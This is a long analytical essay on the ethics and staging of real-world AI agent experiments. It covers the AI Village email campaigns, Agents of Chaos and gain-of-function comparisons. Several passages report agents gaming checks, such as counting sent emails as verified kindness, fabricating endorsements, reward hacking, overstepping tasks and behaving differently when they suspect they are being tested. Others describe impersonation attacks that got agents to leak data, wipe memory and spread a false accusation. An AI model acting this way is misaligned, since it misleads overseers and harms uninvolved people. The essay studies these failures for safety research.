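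There is some evidence that AI can be very good at fundraising. MarketSmart's blog post *The End of Human Fundraising?* mentions a comparison in which AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This is a secondhand account from a company with something to sell, but it fits Tekofsky's explanation better than the idea that newer models have become worse at fundraising.

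The amount raised also leaves out much of what the agents did. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a blogging platform for AI agents that had 37 writers. By comparison, the whole email campaign of 2025 came to about 300 messages. Few people read ClawPrint, but that many comments would have been a serious nuisance on a forum for people.

The fundraiser shows a limit to the argument, though. Donors can ignore an appeal, and they seem to have become more inclined to do so once agents were no longer new. When harm depends on someone's cooperation, other people's wariness can replace some of the protection that agents' lack of skill used to provide. Growing skill matters most for harms like break-ins, which don't need anyone's cooperation.

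### Whether behaviour can improve faster than skill

A more serious objection is that developers train newer models to behave better, which might reduce unsanctioned attempts faster than skill raises the other factors. Some of the early trouble also came from incompetence. An agent that can tell a rejection letter from an endorsement won't send hundreds of false claims about it. Written rules also work better when a model follows instructions more reliably, so the same prompt may protect people better than it did a year earlier.

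The Village offers some support for this. Its 2025 review found that agents from late in the year tended to be more truthful than earlier ones and stayed on task longer. After Sage told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails, Binksmith reported that they were completely changing their approach, but he wrote that on the day Sage introduced the rule.

But the trend isn't uniform. Gemini 3 Pro, a late-2025 model, met a goal of emptying its inbox by archiving every message at once. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from November 2026, as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wants. He also reports reward hacking and frequent mission creep, where the model goes beyond its task. This is one person's opinion of one model, but it casts doubt on the assumption that each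 release behaves better than the last.

It is also hard to measure how often agents misbehave. In November 2025 Tekofsky wrote that the team had not noticed any agent stating in its reasoning that it would lie and then doing so. The team then went through 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which agents expressed an intention to make something up and did it. That count leaves out false claims that agents made without any sign of intent, so most of the 300 emails would not have counted.

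Rare misbehaviour is harder still to rule out. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *n* independent runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3 divided by *n*. In the invented example, the strong agent had to attempt something unsanctioned in fewer than one run in 800 to be as safe as the weak one. Showing this would take about 2,400 runs without an attempt. If a week in the Village counts as one run, a single agent would need 46 years. A developer could run 2,400 copies of a model in a few days, but probably in a test environment, and newer agents increasingly suspect when they are being tested.

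## The objection on behalf of people who never agreed to take part

If the danger of these experiments comes from agents' growing skill, the clumsy agents of 2025 were fairly safe to run. Some critics think even those experiments were unacceptable, because they took time and attention from people who had to deal with the agents' email, and the researchers never asked those people to agree. This objection hardly depends on whether the agents could have done serious damage.

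### The kindness campaign

On 22 December 2025, Binksmith told the Village's ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the message and a model-written summary of the week.

Within minutes, several agents had settled on thank-you emails. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. Haiku later wrote to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, and to the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li. GPT-5.2 thanked the Carpentries, an educational non-profit, and added that no reply was needed, although only replies counted. By then the agents had replaced Sage's test with an easier one, treating an act as verified once the email appeared in their "sent" folder. By Christmas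 Day they claimed 157 acts. The summary mentions only one person who confirmed she was pleased, the owner of a chair-caning business.

The Christmas email to Rob Pike praised his work at length and ended with a notice that he was dealing with an AI system, whose conversations Sage publishes by default. Pike answered on the social network Bluesky with a string of obscenities. He was furious about the harm AI does to society and the planet, and about being thanked by a machine for "striving for simpler software". Another programmer, Dan Abramov, wrote to Opus that spamming people was not kind, and asked it to raise this with the whole Village. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop."

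According to the summary, Opus found van Rossum's complaint at 18:10 on Christmas Day. That can't be right, because the logs Willison recovered show Opus writing to van Rossum at 18:28. The agents probably saw the complaints only after Sage banned unsolicited email, since one agent remarked that the complaints justified the new policy.

Willison thought the Village was an interesting test, and he assumed agents would make mistakes. He objected to researchers letting agents email strangers without a person reviewing the message first. He argued that taking up a stranger's time "needs to remain a uniquely human decision". He also disliked the sender's name, "Claude Opus 4.5", because it led some people to blame Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment.

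Binksmith replied that the agents needed email accounts because the Village tests real-world tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but the reaction was more negative than his team would have predicted. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking quotes him defending the observation of agents with open-ended goals as "generally valuable and important".

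After the ban on email, the agents began preparing code for open-source projects instead. Binksmith added a second rule 37 minutes after announcing the first, this time banning contributions and comments on GitHub. A developer who has to check unwanted code may well lose more time than someone who deletes a thank-you note.

In its summary, AI Digest faults the agents for not understanding consent. Sage's goal is also partly to blame, because it called for as many acts towards people as possible within five days.

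### Flawed patches for Linux

The Village's emails were a side effect Sage had not planned, whereas researchers in two earlier university studies deliberately contacted people without their consent and carried out the studies roughly as planned.

In August 2020, a group at the University of Minnesota tested whether the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, would notice sabotage. The group used false names to submit "hypocrite commits", changes that looked helpful but would have introduced security flaws. Lu, Wu and Pakki explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been looking for the flawed changes.

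The study was very small, and none of its flawed code entered Linux. The letter reports three incorrect patches, all of which the maintainers stopped during discussion. University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) reports four patches, one of them valid. The advisory board's timeline, which Machek (2021) quotes in a reply on the kernel's mailing list, lists five messages sent under false identities.

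The clean-up was far bigger. In April 2021 the same group sent in more patches, this time in good faith but of poor quality, and the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the whole University of Minnesota. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, the board then had to re-review 435 changes linked to the university, or 145 for each deliberately flawed patch. Sharma's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that the work took more than 80 developers and that Kroah-Hartman reverted 37 patches.

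Some of this burden came from the maintainers' reaction. Machek pointed out that on 29 April the kernel side was still saying the university had contributed in bad faith, and asked whether it owed Minnesota an apology as well. But the maintainers had good reason to doubt code from a group that had just deceived them, and they couldn't tell which changes to trust without checking them.

The ethics review seems to have failed at the first step, deciding whether the study was research on people. The MetaFilter forum post *How to get your University banned in 1 easy step* (2021) reports that the university's institutional review board, the committee that vets such research, apparently agreed that the study was not. That is hard to defend, because the study measured whether particular people would fall for a trick. The department's leaders said in a statement, which Meissner (2021) copied into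 *Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study*, that they learned the details only on 21 April 2021, eight months later.

Commenters on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) disagreed about the harm. One thought it absurd to compare "trivial timewasting" with medical experiments on unwilling patients. Another, who had helped raise the original complaint, replied that any harmful effect of an experiment without consent is unethical, including wasted time. The researchers eventually adopted a view close to the second and apologised for wasting the maintainers' effort.

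### Comments from people who didn't exist

People post opinions on the Reddit forum r/changemyview and invite others to argue them out of those opinions. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts to measure whether the comments changed anyone's mind. They told neither the users nor the moderators, although the forum bans undisclosed AI. Some comments were written as if by a black man or a survivor of sexual assault, and a moderator complained about this to Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

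A university spokeswoman told Ho (2025) that an ethics committee had reviewed this study as one of four in a project on using AI to reduce polarisation in political debate. According to Notebookcheck, the moderators alleged that the committee had approved values-based arguments, and that the researchers then switched to arguments personalised for each user without seeking new approval.

The moderators learned of the study from the researchers after it was over, and made it public on 26 April 2025. They complained to the university, while Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* quotes the researchers' defence that the benefits outweighed the risks. But in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers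 have to inform participants even about low risks, because people who take part in a study are doing researchers a service.

A less intrusive design was available. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, as the moderators told Retraction Watch. An offline test can't show whether the person who posted an opinion would have changed it, but it doesn't require anyone on the forum to confide in a machine.

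### Why an ethics committee might never see an agent experiment

The Menlo Report (2012) adapts research ethics to computing. It grew out of workshops that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned (Tene and Polonetsky, 2021, *Beyond IRBs*). It takes three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, the foundation of American rules on human subjects. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires researchers to weigh and reduce harm, and justice requires a fair distribution of burdens. The Menlo Report adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest, which includes being open about methods and accountable for results.

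A computing study can affect people without having any human subjects in the usual sense. For example, researchers who probe a network may slow it down for everyone who uses it. The Menlo Report says researchers should identify who might be affected and consider their interests, even when those people are not the targets of the research. The Village did well on openness, since it labelled its emails as coming from an AI and published its records, but it did worse at considering the recipients before the agents wrote to them.

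The legal definitions are narrower. Duke University Health System (2026), in guidance for its investigators, quotes the US government's definition of research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Duke takes this to require a plan, made in advance, to answer a question by collecting and analysing data. A study also needs a human subject, meaning a living person about whom the researchers obtain information by interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information they use.

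An agent experiment can meet neither condition. Releasing agents to see what happens may not count as a plan to answer a question, and researchers can say they are studying the agent, not the people it writes to. The American rules also mainly bind federally funded research, so a charity or company that pays for its own experiments may not have a committee to ask.

The kindness campaign was closer to research on human subjects than this suggests. Sage told its agents to find out whether each person appreciated the act, and it kept a record of the replies. That looks a lot like obtaining information about people by interacting with them. A committee might have exempted the goal from full review as low-risk, but it would have been hard to defend the claim that only the agents were under study.

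Review also works badly when the agent chooses the method. The Zurich researchers allegedly departed from their approved plan, whereas the Village's agents made up most of their plan after Sage had set the goal, which didn't mention email. A committee can't approve a procedure that doesn't exist yet, but it could approve limits, such as whom the agents may contact, through which channels and how often.

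Researchers are poorly placed to set these limits alone. Pressure to publish and win grants can conflict with ethical considerations, as Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013) observe in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, a companion to the Menlo Report.

### What the objection rules out

The objection applies to far less than all open-world research. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, call the Zurich study unethical without reservation but defend transparent experiments. Most of the Village's goals don't require contact with strangers, and some people are glad to hear from the agents. Carrigan (2026), in *A call for experiments in LLM villages*, describes a "strange and fascinating" conversation with the Village's Opus 4.5 that felt to him like the start of a research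 collaboration. After the ban, the agents built a prototype website where people could ask for help, at the suggestion of someone who had contacted Opus for an interview.

It is harder to say what should count as permission. Willison's standard, that a person should make the decision, is not enough. The Zurich researchers read every comment before posting it, as Willison noted in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, and people condemned their study anyway. Requiring consent before any contact is too strict, because a request for consent is also an unsolicited message. Binksmith describes an approval rule the Village later adopted that falls somewhere in between, since staff guess on the recipient's behalf whether a message is worth receiving.

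One reasonable way to draw the line is by what people have invited. Apple asks developers to submit apps, so the researchers whose agent submitted a breathing-exercise app were using its review process more or less as intended. Linux maintainers also ask for patches, but they expect honest ones, and the Minnesota group abused that invitation. Pike's address was technically public because it was attached to his code, but that is far from an invitation to send him fan mail.

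This still leaves studies that only work if people don't know about them. Companies often send their own staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks, but a reader of LWN pointed out that someone senior has normally authorised the exercise and that employees have accepted the terms of use. The Minnesota researchers could have tried something similar by asking the kernel's leadership for permission without telling individual reviewers, but nobody can give that permission for everyone with an email address.

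### Small certain costs and rare severe ones

If the agents sent 300 emails and each took up two minutes of its recipient's time, the total would be ten hours, or $500 at $50 an hour. A one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 million of damage has an expected cost of $1,000, twice as much. The figures are invented, but they suggest that Binksmith was right about the time wasted and that anyone who simply adds up costs should worry more about the rare disaster.

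The sum looks different to someone who receives emails from many agents. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, reports a sharp rise in AI-written emails that pretend to take a personal interest in him. The security expert Bruce Schneier received one from an agent that said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 (Schneier, *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). By its own account, the agent had three rules, which covered identity, forgery and passing itself off as human, but not bothering strangers.

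Schneier suspects that models learn from their training data that he is someone to write to about security. If so, agents in unrelated experiments will keep writing to the same well-known people, and each research team will see only its own few messages. The Menlo Report's principle of justice is relevant because a small total burden can still fall very unevenly.

People also tolerate more when machine-written messages are rare. In the 1980s Pike himself designed Mark V. Shaney, a program that posted imitation text to an online discussion group and fooled many readers (Language Log, *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond*, 2026). By the standards people applied to Zurich, it was worse than the Village's emails, which disclosed that they were machine-written. But it was one program in one group, and readers in 2026 have to get through far more machine-written text.

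For people who think consent is a right, the arithmetic matters little, because a study may not take even two minutes from someone without asking. Their objection applied to the Village's first four models as much as to its latest, so it is a poor guide to when an experiment's agents have become too capable.

Consent is also least useful against the worst harms. A researcher can ask someone before an agent emails them, or decide not to send the email. But researchers couldn't have asked the open-source maintainer whom an agent targeted in one of the AI Security Institute's tests, because they didn't know beforehand whom the agent would choose. When researchers can't tell in advance who is at risk, they can protect those people only by limiting what the agent can do.

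## The case for raising the stakes in stages

Researchers can begin an experiment with tight limits on what an agent can do and loosen them in steps, with each step depending on the results of the one before. This approach, called staged escalation, accepts that some questions can only be studied with real services and real people, and that a capable agent can do serious damage among them. Researchers should have evidence from a safer setting before they let an agent into a riskier one.

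### How other fields do it

The clearest statement of the rule comes from a biotechnology law, the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), which covers the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms into the environment without specific containment measures. Its preamble sets out a "step by step" principle. Researchers gradually reduce containment and increase the scale of release, and take each new step only if the earlier ones indicate that it will be safe for human health and the environment. The concern is that organisms can reproduce, cross borders and have irreversible effects.

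The directive's articles set out a procedure for applying this principle. Before a release, researchers send a national authority their own assessment of the environmental risk, along with details of the organism, the site, the staff's training and the plans for monitoring and emergencies. The authority normally has 90 days to reply, and the researchers can't start without its written consent. Afterwards they report what they found about the release's risks to health and the environment. If they learn something new about the risk along the way, they must immediately take protective measures and tell the authority, which can change, suspend or end the release.

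Drug trials follow a similar pattern. In phase 1, doctors typically give a new drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to check its safety and find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they usually give it to up to a few hundred patients and look for side effects and signs that it works. In phase 3, hundreds or thousands of patients receive either the drug or an alternative, and doctors compare the results. The company decides whether to propose the next phase, but regulators and ethics committees can refuse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a cautious rollout modelled on clinical trials among the priorities for studying how AI affects users' mental health.

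A simpler proposal comes from research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. In a 2013 article in *Science*, Edward Parson and David Keith suggested that governments allow very small outdoor experiments and declare a moratorium on large ones. Governments would base the limits on an experiment's size, not on the results of earlier trials. This rule is easier to apply than a ladder because nobody has to interpret evidence, but it gives no guidance on when to raise the limit.

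### A ladder for agents

The set of people and systems an AI agent can affect is the obvious thing to widen gradually. The table shows one way to divide the widening into steps. Each step would also need its own caps on money, accounts and reach.

| Setting | Who may be harmed by a mistake | What researchers can learn | What they still won't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated services | Nobody outside the laboratory | How the agent behaves over thousands of runs | How it handles anything the designers left out |
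| Live services with test accounts | The companies running the services | Whether the agent copes with real websites | How people respond to it |
| Real tools among consenting participants | The participants | How the agent handles conflict and deception | How people who didn't volunteer would react |
| Supervised contact with the public | People whom a reviewer lets the agent contact | Whether outsiders want what the agent offers | What the agent would do without a reviewer |
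| Unsupervised contact with the public | Anyone the agent can reach | How the agent behaves when nobody checks first | How often rare failures happen |

*AI Sandboxes* (2026) sets out stages for physical systems, but its rule for designing them is useful here too. Each stage relaxes one assumption, which introduces a characteristic risk and produces a specific kind of evidence. If researchers gave an agent a bank account and access to strangers on the same day and something went wrong, they would struggle to tell which change caused it.

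Several plans for testing agents in stages appeared in 2026, mostly for commercial products. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends six stages. Developers first replay known failures, then stress-test the agent in simulation, and then give it tools in a sandbox while testers attack it. Next, in shadow mode, the agent works on live data but can't change anything. Developers then release it to a small share of users, with a quick way to withdraw it, and keep monitoring it from then on.

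*CAGE-1* (2026) classifies companies' agents by what they are allowed to do. At the lowest of its five levels, an agent works only in a sandbox. At higher levels, it can prepare actions for a person to approve, and at the top it runs approved workflows under continuous monitoring. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) has four stages of autonomy, and an agent advances by demonstrating reliability.

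A company raises the stakes in stages because it wants to use the agent at the final stage. Researchers can stop as soon as they have answered their question, which may be at a much earlier stage. To find out whether agents fall for impostors, for example, they can recruit people to play the impostors rather than involve strangers.

Shadow mode would have suited the AI Village well. Sage could have let its agents write emails to charities for a week without sending any. Staff would have found the invented endorsements and addresses in the drafts, and no charity would have received them. But nobody replies to an unsent email, so shadow mode shows an agent's first move and very little of what would follow.

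Sage gave its agents more freedom at first and restricted them later, adding an approval step only after they had emailed strangers. Replies are still exempt, so the Village now has both supervised and unsupervised contact with the public. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that no single level of autonomy can describe a system. It recommends stating separately who chooses the goal, who turns it into actions and which constraints operate outside the model. The same agent could reasonably be allowed to run its own blog freely but need approval for every email.

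### Twenty researchers against six agents

*Agents of Chaos* describes an experiment with real tools and consenting participants. In February 2026, researchers from Northeastern University and other institutions set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, memory and a scheduler. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could talk to people by email and on the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command their machines allowed and rewrite their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks, and the team encouraged them to try to break the agents.

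Participants often succeeded in manipulating the agents. One hurried an agent called Ash into handing over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number but then passed on the whole email that contained it. (The researchers had invented Jarvis's owner and his data.) A participant also changed their display name to match that of Ash's owner. Ash spotted the trick in the channel where they had already been talking, but in a new private channel it was fooled and followed instructions to delete its memory files and hand over administrative access.

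The agents resisted other attacks. Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even when the participant called it a harmless exercise. Jarvis refused to edit email records directly on the server. In another test, an agent decoded a disguised message, recognised it as an attempt to steal data and refused to pass it on to other agents.

These successes are fairly weak evidence of safety. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed before one of them succeeded. *Agents of Chaos* was also designed to show that vulnerabilities exist, which takes only one example, and not to measure how often agents fail. A study like this can give researchers a good reason to keep an agent away from the public, but it could not have shown that moving to the next stage was safe, even if every attack had failed.

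The failures don't settle the matter either, because the team had not followed OpenClaw's security recommendation against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels. A better set-up might have blocked some of the attacks, so the sensible response under the step-by-step rule would be to fix the set-up and repeat the experiment with the same kind of participants.

The experiment also reached beyond the people who had agreed to it. Ash could post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and one of its posts named six researchers without their consent. After the two weeks ended, a participant posing as Ash's owner told it about an invented emergency, accused a named person of planning violence, and asked it to spread the word. Ash emailed the accusation to everyone on its mailing list and to others. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but the site had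 suspended its account for an unrelated reason.

The twenty participants could consent only for themselves. A mail server that delivered messages only to participants would have kept the false accusation inside the group, whatever anyone persuaded Ash to do. Researchers who study agents among volunteers therefore have to check whom the agents' tools can reach, as well as who has signed up.

### Results that expire

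AI developers replace their models every few months, whereas a genetically modified plant stays much the same from its first field trial to its last, and a drug usually keeps the same active ingredient from one trial phase to the next. If researchers test an agent among volunteers in March and then swap in a newer model before the agent contacts the public in June, the March results come from a different agent.

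*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) proposes putting each new version of a component through a sandbox and shadow mode again before it replaces the old one. The European Union similarly requires researchers to tell the authority before modifying a release in a way that could affect its risks. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that help run IT systems, recommends a less demanding check, which is to replay representative failures after any update to the model, its tools or its knowledge.

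Replaying old failures shows whether the new model has the old faults, but it can't reveal new abilities, because earlier models left no record of using them. Replaying the Village's misaddressed emails from November 2025 would have given little warning that Claude Opus 4.5 would work out Rob Pike's email address a month later.

Repeating all the steps for every model would be slow. If the four steps before unsupervised contact took two weeks each and developers released a successor after four months, each model would be in testing for almost half its time as the newest version. The Village had 27 models in August 2026, and each would have needed its own results.

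Some evidence remains useful when the model changes, such as a discovery that GitHub exposes programmers' email addresses or that agents can get around a consent rule through Moltbook. The European Union allows a lighter approval procedure once there is enough experience of releasing particular organisms into particular ecosystems. Researchers can build up similar experience of the websites and people their agents deal with, but each new model makes their experience with the agent itself less relevant.

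Results can also become outdated without a new model. Halfway through *Agents of Chaos*, an update to OpenClaw fixed a bug that had often kept scheduled tasks from running. Until then, a person usually had to notice the failure and restart the task, so the bug had accidentally provided some supervision. The fix seems to have made little difference, since the agents still rarely scheduled anything unless their owners told them to, but the team couldn't have known that beforehand. Casper and Mindermann add that an agent that keeps information between sessions may stop behaving as it did when someone approved it, so they conclude that approval can't be a one-time decision.

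### Too few runs in the settings that matter

Rare failures are an even harder problem for a ladder. If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule of thumb for clean runs comes from the fact that this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. In a simulation, researchers could run an agent 3,000 times and, if nothing went wrong, rule out a failure rate much above one in 1,000.

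Trials with volunteers are too small to rule out rare failures. Twenty participants over 14 days make 280 participant-days. Even if each day counted as an independent run and every attack had failed, the true rate of successful attacks could still have been around one in 93. Ruling out much rarer failures takes thousands of runs, and staff who read every message before an agent sends it can't easily supervise that many.

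The evidence is therefore weakest where a failure would do the most harm. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* proposes statistical limits on rare, severe failures during simulated testing, where there can be enough runs to calculate them. But according to *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, "a claim may never be promoted above the highest rung actually evaluated", so a limit calculated in simulation can't be claimed for real settings. Both rules are sensible, but together they leave researchers unable to show that a rare disaster is unlikely among real people, because real settings provide too few runs.

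A handful of runs can mislead researchers even about common failures. In *Agents of Chaos*, a participant asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but Doug refused and Mira complied. Anyone who tested only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Kapoor and colleagues warn that results in open-world evaluations can vary more between runs than between agents.

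Drug regulators also face this problem. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000 people, so regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a drug and can withdraw it later. Researchers could handle misleading emails sent by agents in a similar way, because each one does limited harm and the first complaints can lead to a fix. This doesn't work for a failure that could be catastrophic the first time it happens. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* sets a more realistic standard for physical agents, which should complete enough supervised repetitions for researchers to understand their ordinary failures before the agents run unattended.

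### When little is at stake

Raising the stakes in stages also works only if an agent's behaviour in a safe setting is a reasonable guide to its behaviour in a riskier one. An agent that can tell the two apart might behave well only during tests and so pass every early stage. Casper and Mindermann make it a priority to develop tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, since such a model might hide dangerous abilities or misaligned behaviour.

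Sandbox tests can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. An agent that treats its surroundings as a simulation, as the Village's Gemini 3 Pro seemed to, might be careless in a sandbox but more careful with people it believes are real. Researchers could then hold back a fairly safe agent.

The people differ between settings too. The participants in *Agents of Chaos* were AI researchers who knew they were dealing with agents and often tried to trick them. They were probably tougher attackers than most members of the public, but also harder to fool with a false claim. Some harms also can't appear when the stakes are low. For example, an agent without a bank account can't overspend. Geoengineering researchers have a similar problem, since an outdoor trial small enough to be harmless is also too small to show how the climate would respond to full-scale deployment.

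Researchers can partly check for this by measuring the same behaviour at successive stages. If an agent makes false claims in 5% of its emails both in simulation and among volunteers, the simulation is probably a decent guide to that behaviour. If the rate rises to 20% among volunteers, researchers learn that the simulation understated the problem before the agent emails any strangers. This check works only for faults common enough to appear in at least one stage.

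### Who decides on the next step

Raising the stakes in stages helps little if the only people judging the results are those who want to continue. An authority has to approve each release of a modified organism, but Sage itself decides when its agents are ready for wider contact. Casper and Mindermann recommend that independent evaluators check whether agents meet the criteria for deployment. They also point to Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out a process for testing high-risk AI systems, including registration, participants' consent and plans for withdrawal. But an experiment like the Village may not count as high-risk under the Act.

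Researchers can commit themselves in advance even without an outside authority. For physical agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends registering stop conditions before supervised trials begin. Sage could have done the same before its 2025 email campaign by announcing that a single invented endorsement would end all outreach. The four Claude agents mostly began to misstate facts after sending five to ten emails each about their puzzle game, so the rule would probably have stopped them within the first 40 or so, provided someone was reading the emails.

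## Whether gain-of-function research is the right comparison

Researchers who raise the stakes in stages assume that they may eventually run the risky version of an experiment. Virologists have argued since 2011 about experiments that critics think nobody should run at all. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the dispute concerns the small part of it that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Since at least 2023, people in AI have borrowed the term for tests of dangerous abilities. The comparison is loaded because people who accept it are more likely to accept a ban.

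### Fifteen years of pauses and rules

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious among ferrets. The virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. Both groups were looking for genetic warning signs that health authorities could watch for in natural strains. An advisory board to the US government recommended against publishing the papers, as *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts. The board feared that someone could use the details to make a weapon.

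In early 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on gain-of-function research. The pause lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

In October 2014 the US government began its own pause, stopping new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent or more contagious among mammals. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) reports that the pause affected 18 of the more than 250 projects on these viruses at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. In 2017 a review framework replaced the pause, and risky projects could again get funding if they passed the review.

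A broader policy from 2024, due to start on 6 May 2025, never took effect, though universities had prepared for it. On 5 May the White House issued an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In May and June, NIH issued notices on terminating or suspending dangerous projects. But in September Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky virology.

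The replacement came out on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late. In it, the United States Government (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", defined as work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an organism more harmful, helping it spread and making it resist treatment. An independent body must review any project that might meet the definition before an agency can fund it. Researchers who find that their work may already meet the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

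The policy has large gaps. It can't stop privately funded research without further legislation. The 2025 suspensions also stay in force until agencies issue their guidance and set up the reviews, and universities have until January 2027 to form their own committees.

Simon Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of gain-of-function research, was delighted by the new US policy, which he says prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, 2026). The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy could slow the US response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members.

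### Two estimates 40 million times apart

Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the 2014 pause because they thought nobody had properly measured the risk. They offered a rough calculation for work on a contagious, deadly influenza virus:

*chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads widely × number of people infected × share of them who die*

US laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported four infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. The paper put the chance that such an infection would spread out of control at 5% to 60%, so the chance of starting a pandemic was roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. It assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of about 7 billion people, the same share as in past influenza pandemics, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. That gives an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million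 deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

(The paper gives 2 million as the lowest death toll from a pandemic, but its own inputs give about 17 million, and only a figure near that leads to 2,000 expected deaths. It looks like a slip, and it doesn't affect the conclusion.)

Only the first factor comes from a record of laboratory accidents. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, US laboratories reported 11 infections across all safety levels between 2004 and 2010, and none of the infected people died or infected anyone else. Everything after the first infection is extrapolated from models and past pandemics. Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged that their figures might be too high, partly because most of this research takes place in laboratories with extra precautions. The figures might also be too low, because countries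 with weaker standards could take up the work.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), Fouchier recalculated the risk for his own laboratory, to which ten people had access. He concluded that a worker would catch the virus and pass it on less than once every 33 billion years.

He gave a frequency but no death toll. Even if every such event killed 1.4 billion people, his figure would mean only about 0.04 expected deaths a year, compared with Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure of 1.4 million. The table shows where the difference comes from. The objections in its last column are from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

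| Fouchier's assumption | Divides the risk by about | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Only infections with viruses count, and the US reports contained none | 14 | A record with no cases can't establish a rate this low |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs prevent infections | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Staff have had a vaccine against the virus | 3 | The accident record already includes many vaccinated workers |
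| Staff take antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | The drugs may not work on an engineered strain |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more likely, if someone detects the infection in time |
| Exposed staff go into quarantine | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and nobody quarantines an infection they haven't noticed |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | The point of using ferrets was to predict danger to people |

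The first row also reflects a switch from counting laboratories to counting people with access. Together, the seven factors divide the risk by about 40 million. Reduced shedding and quarantine account for a factor of 10,000, and Fouchier had no direct measurement of either effect.

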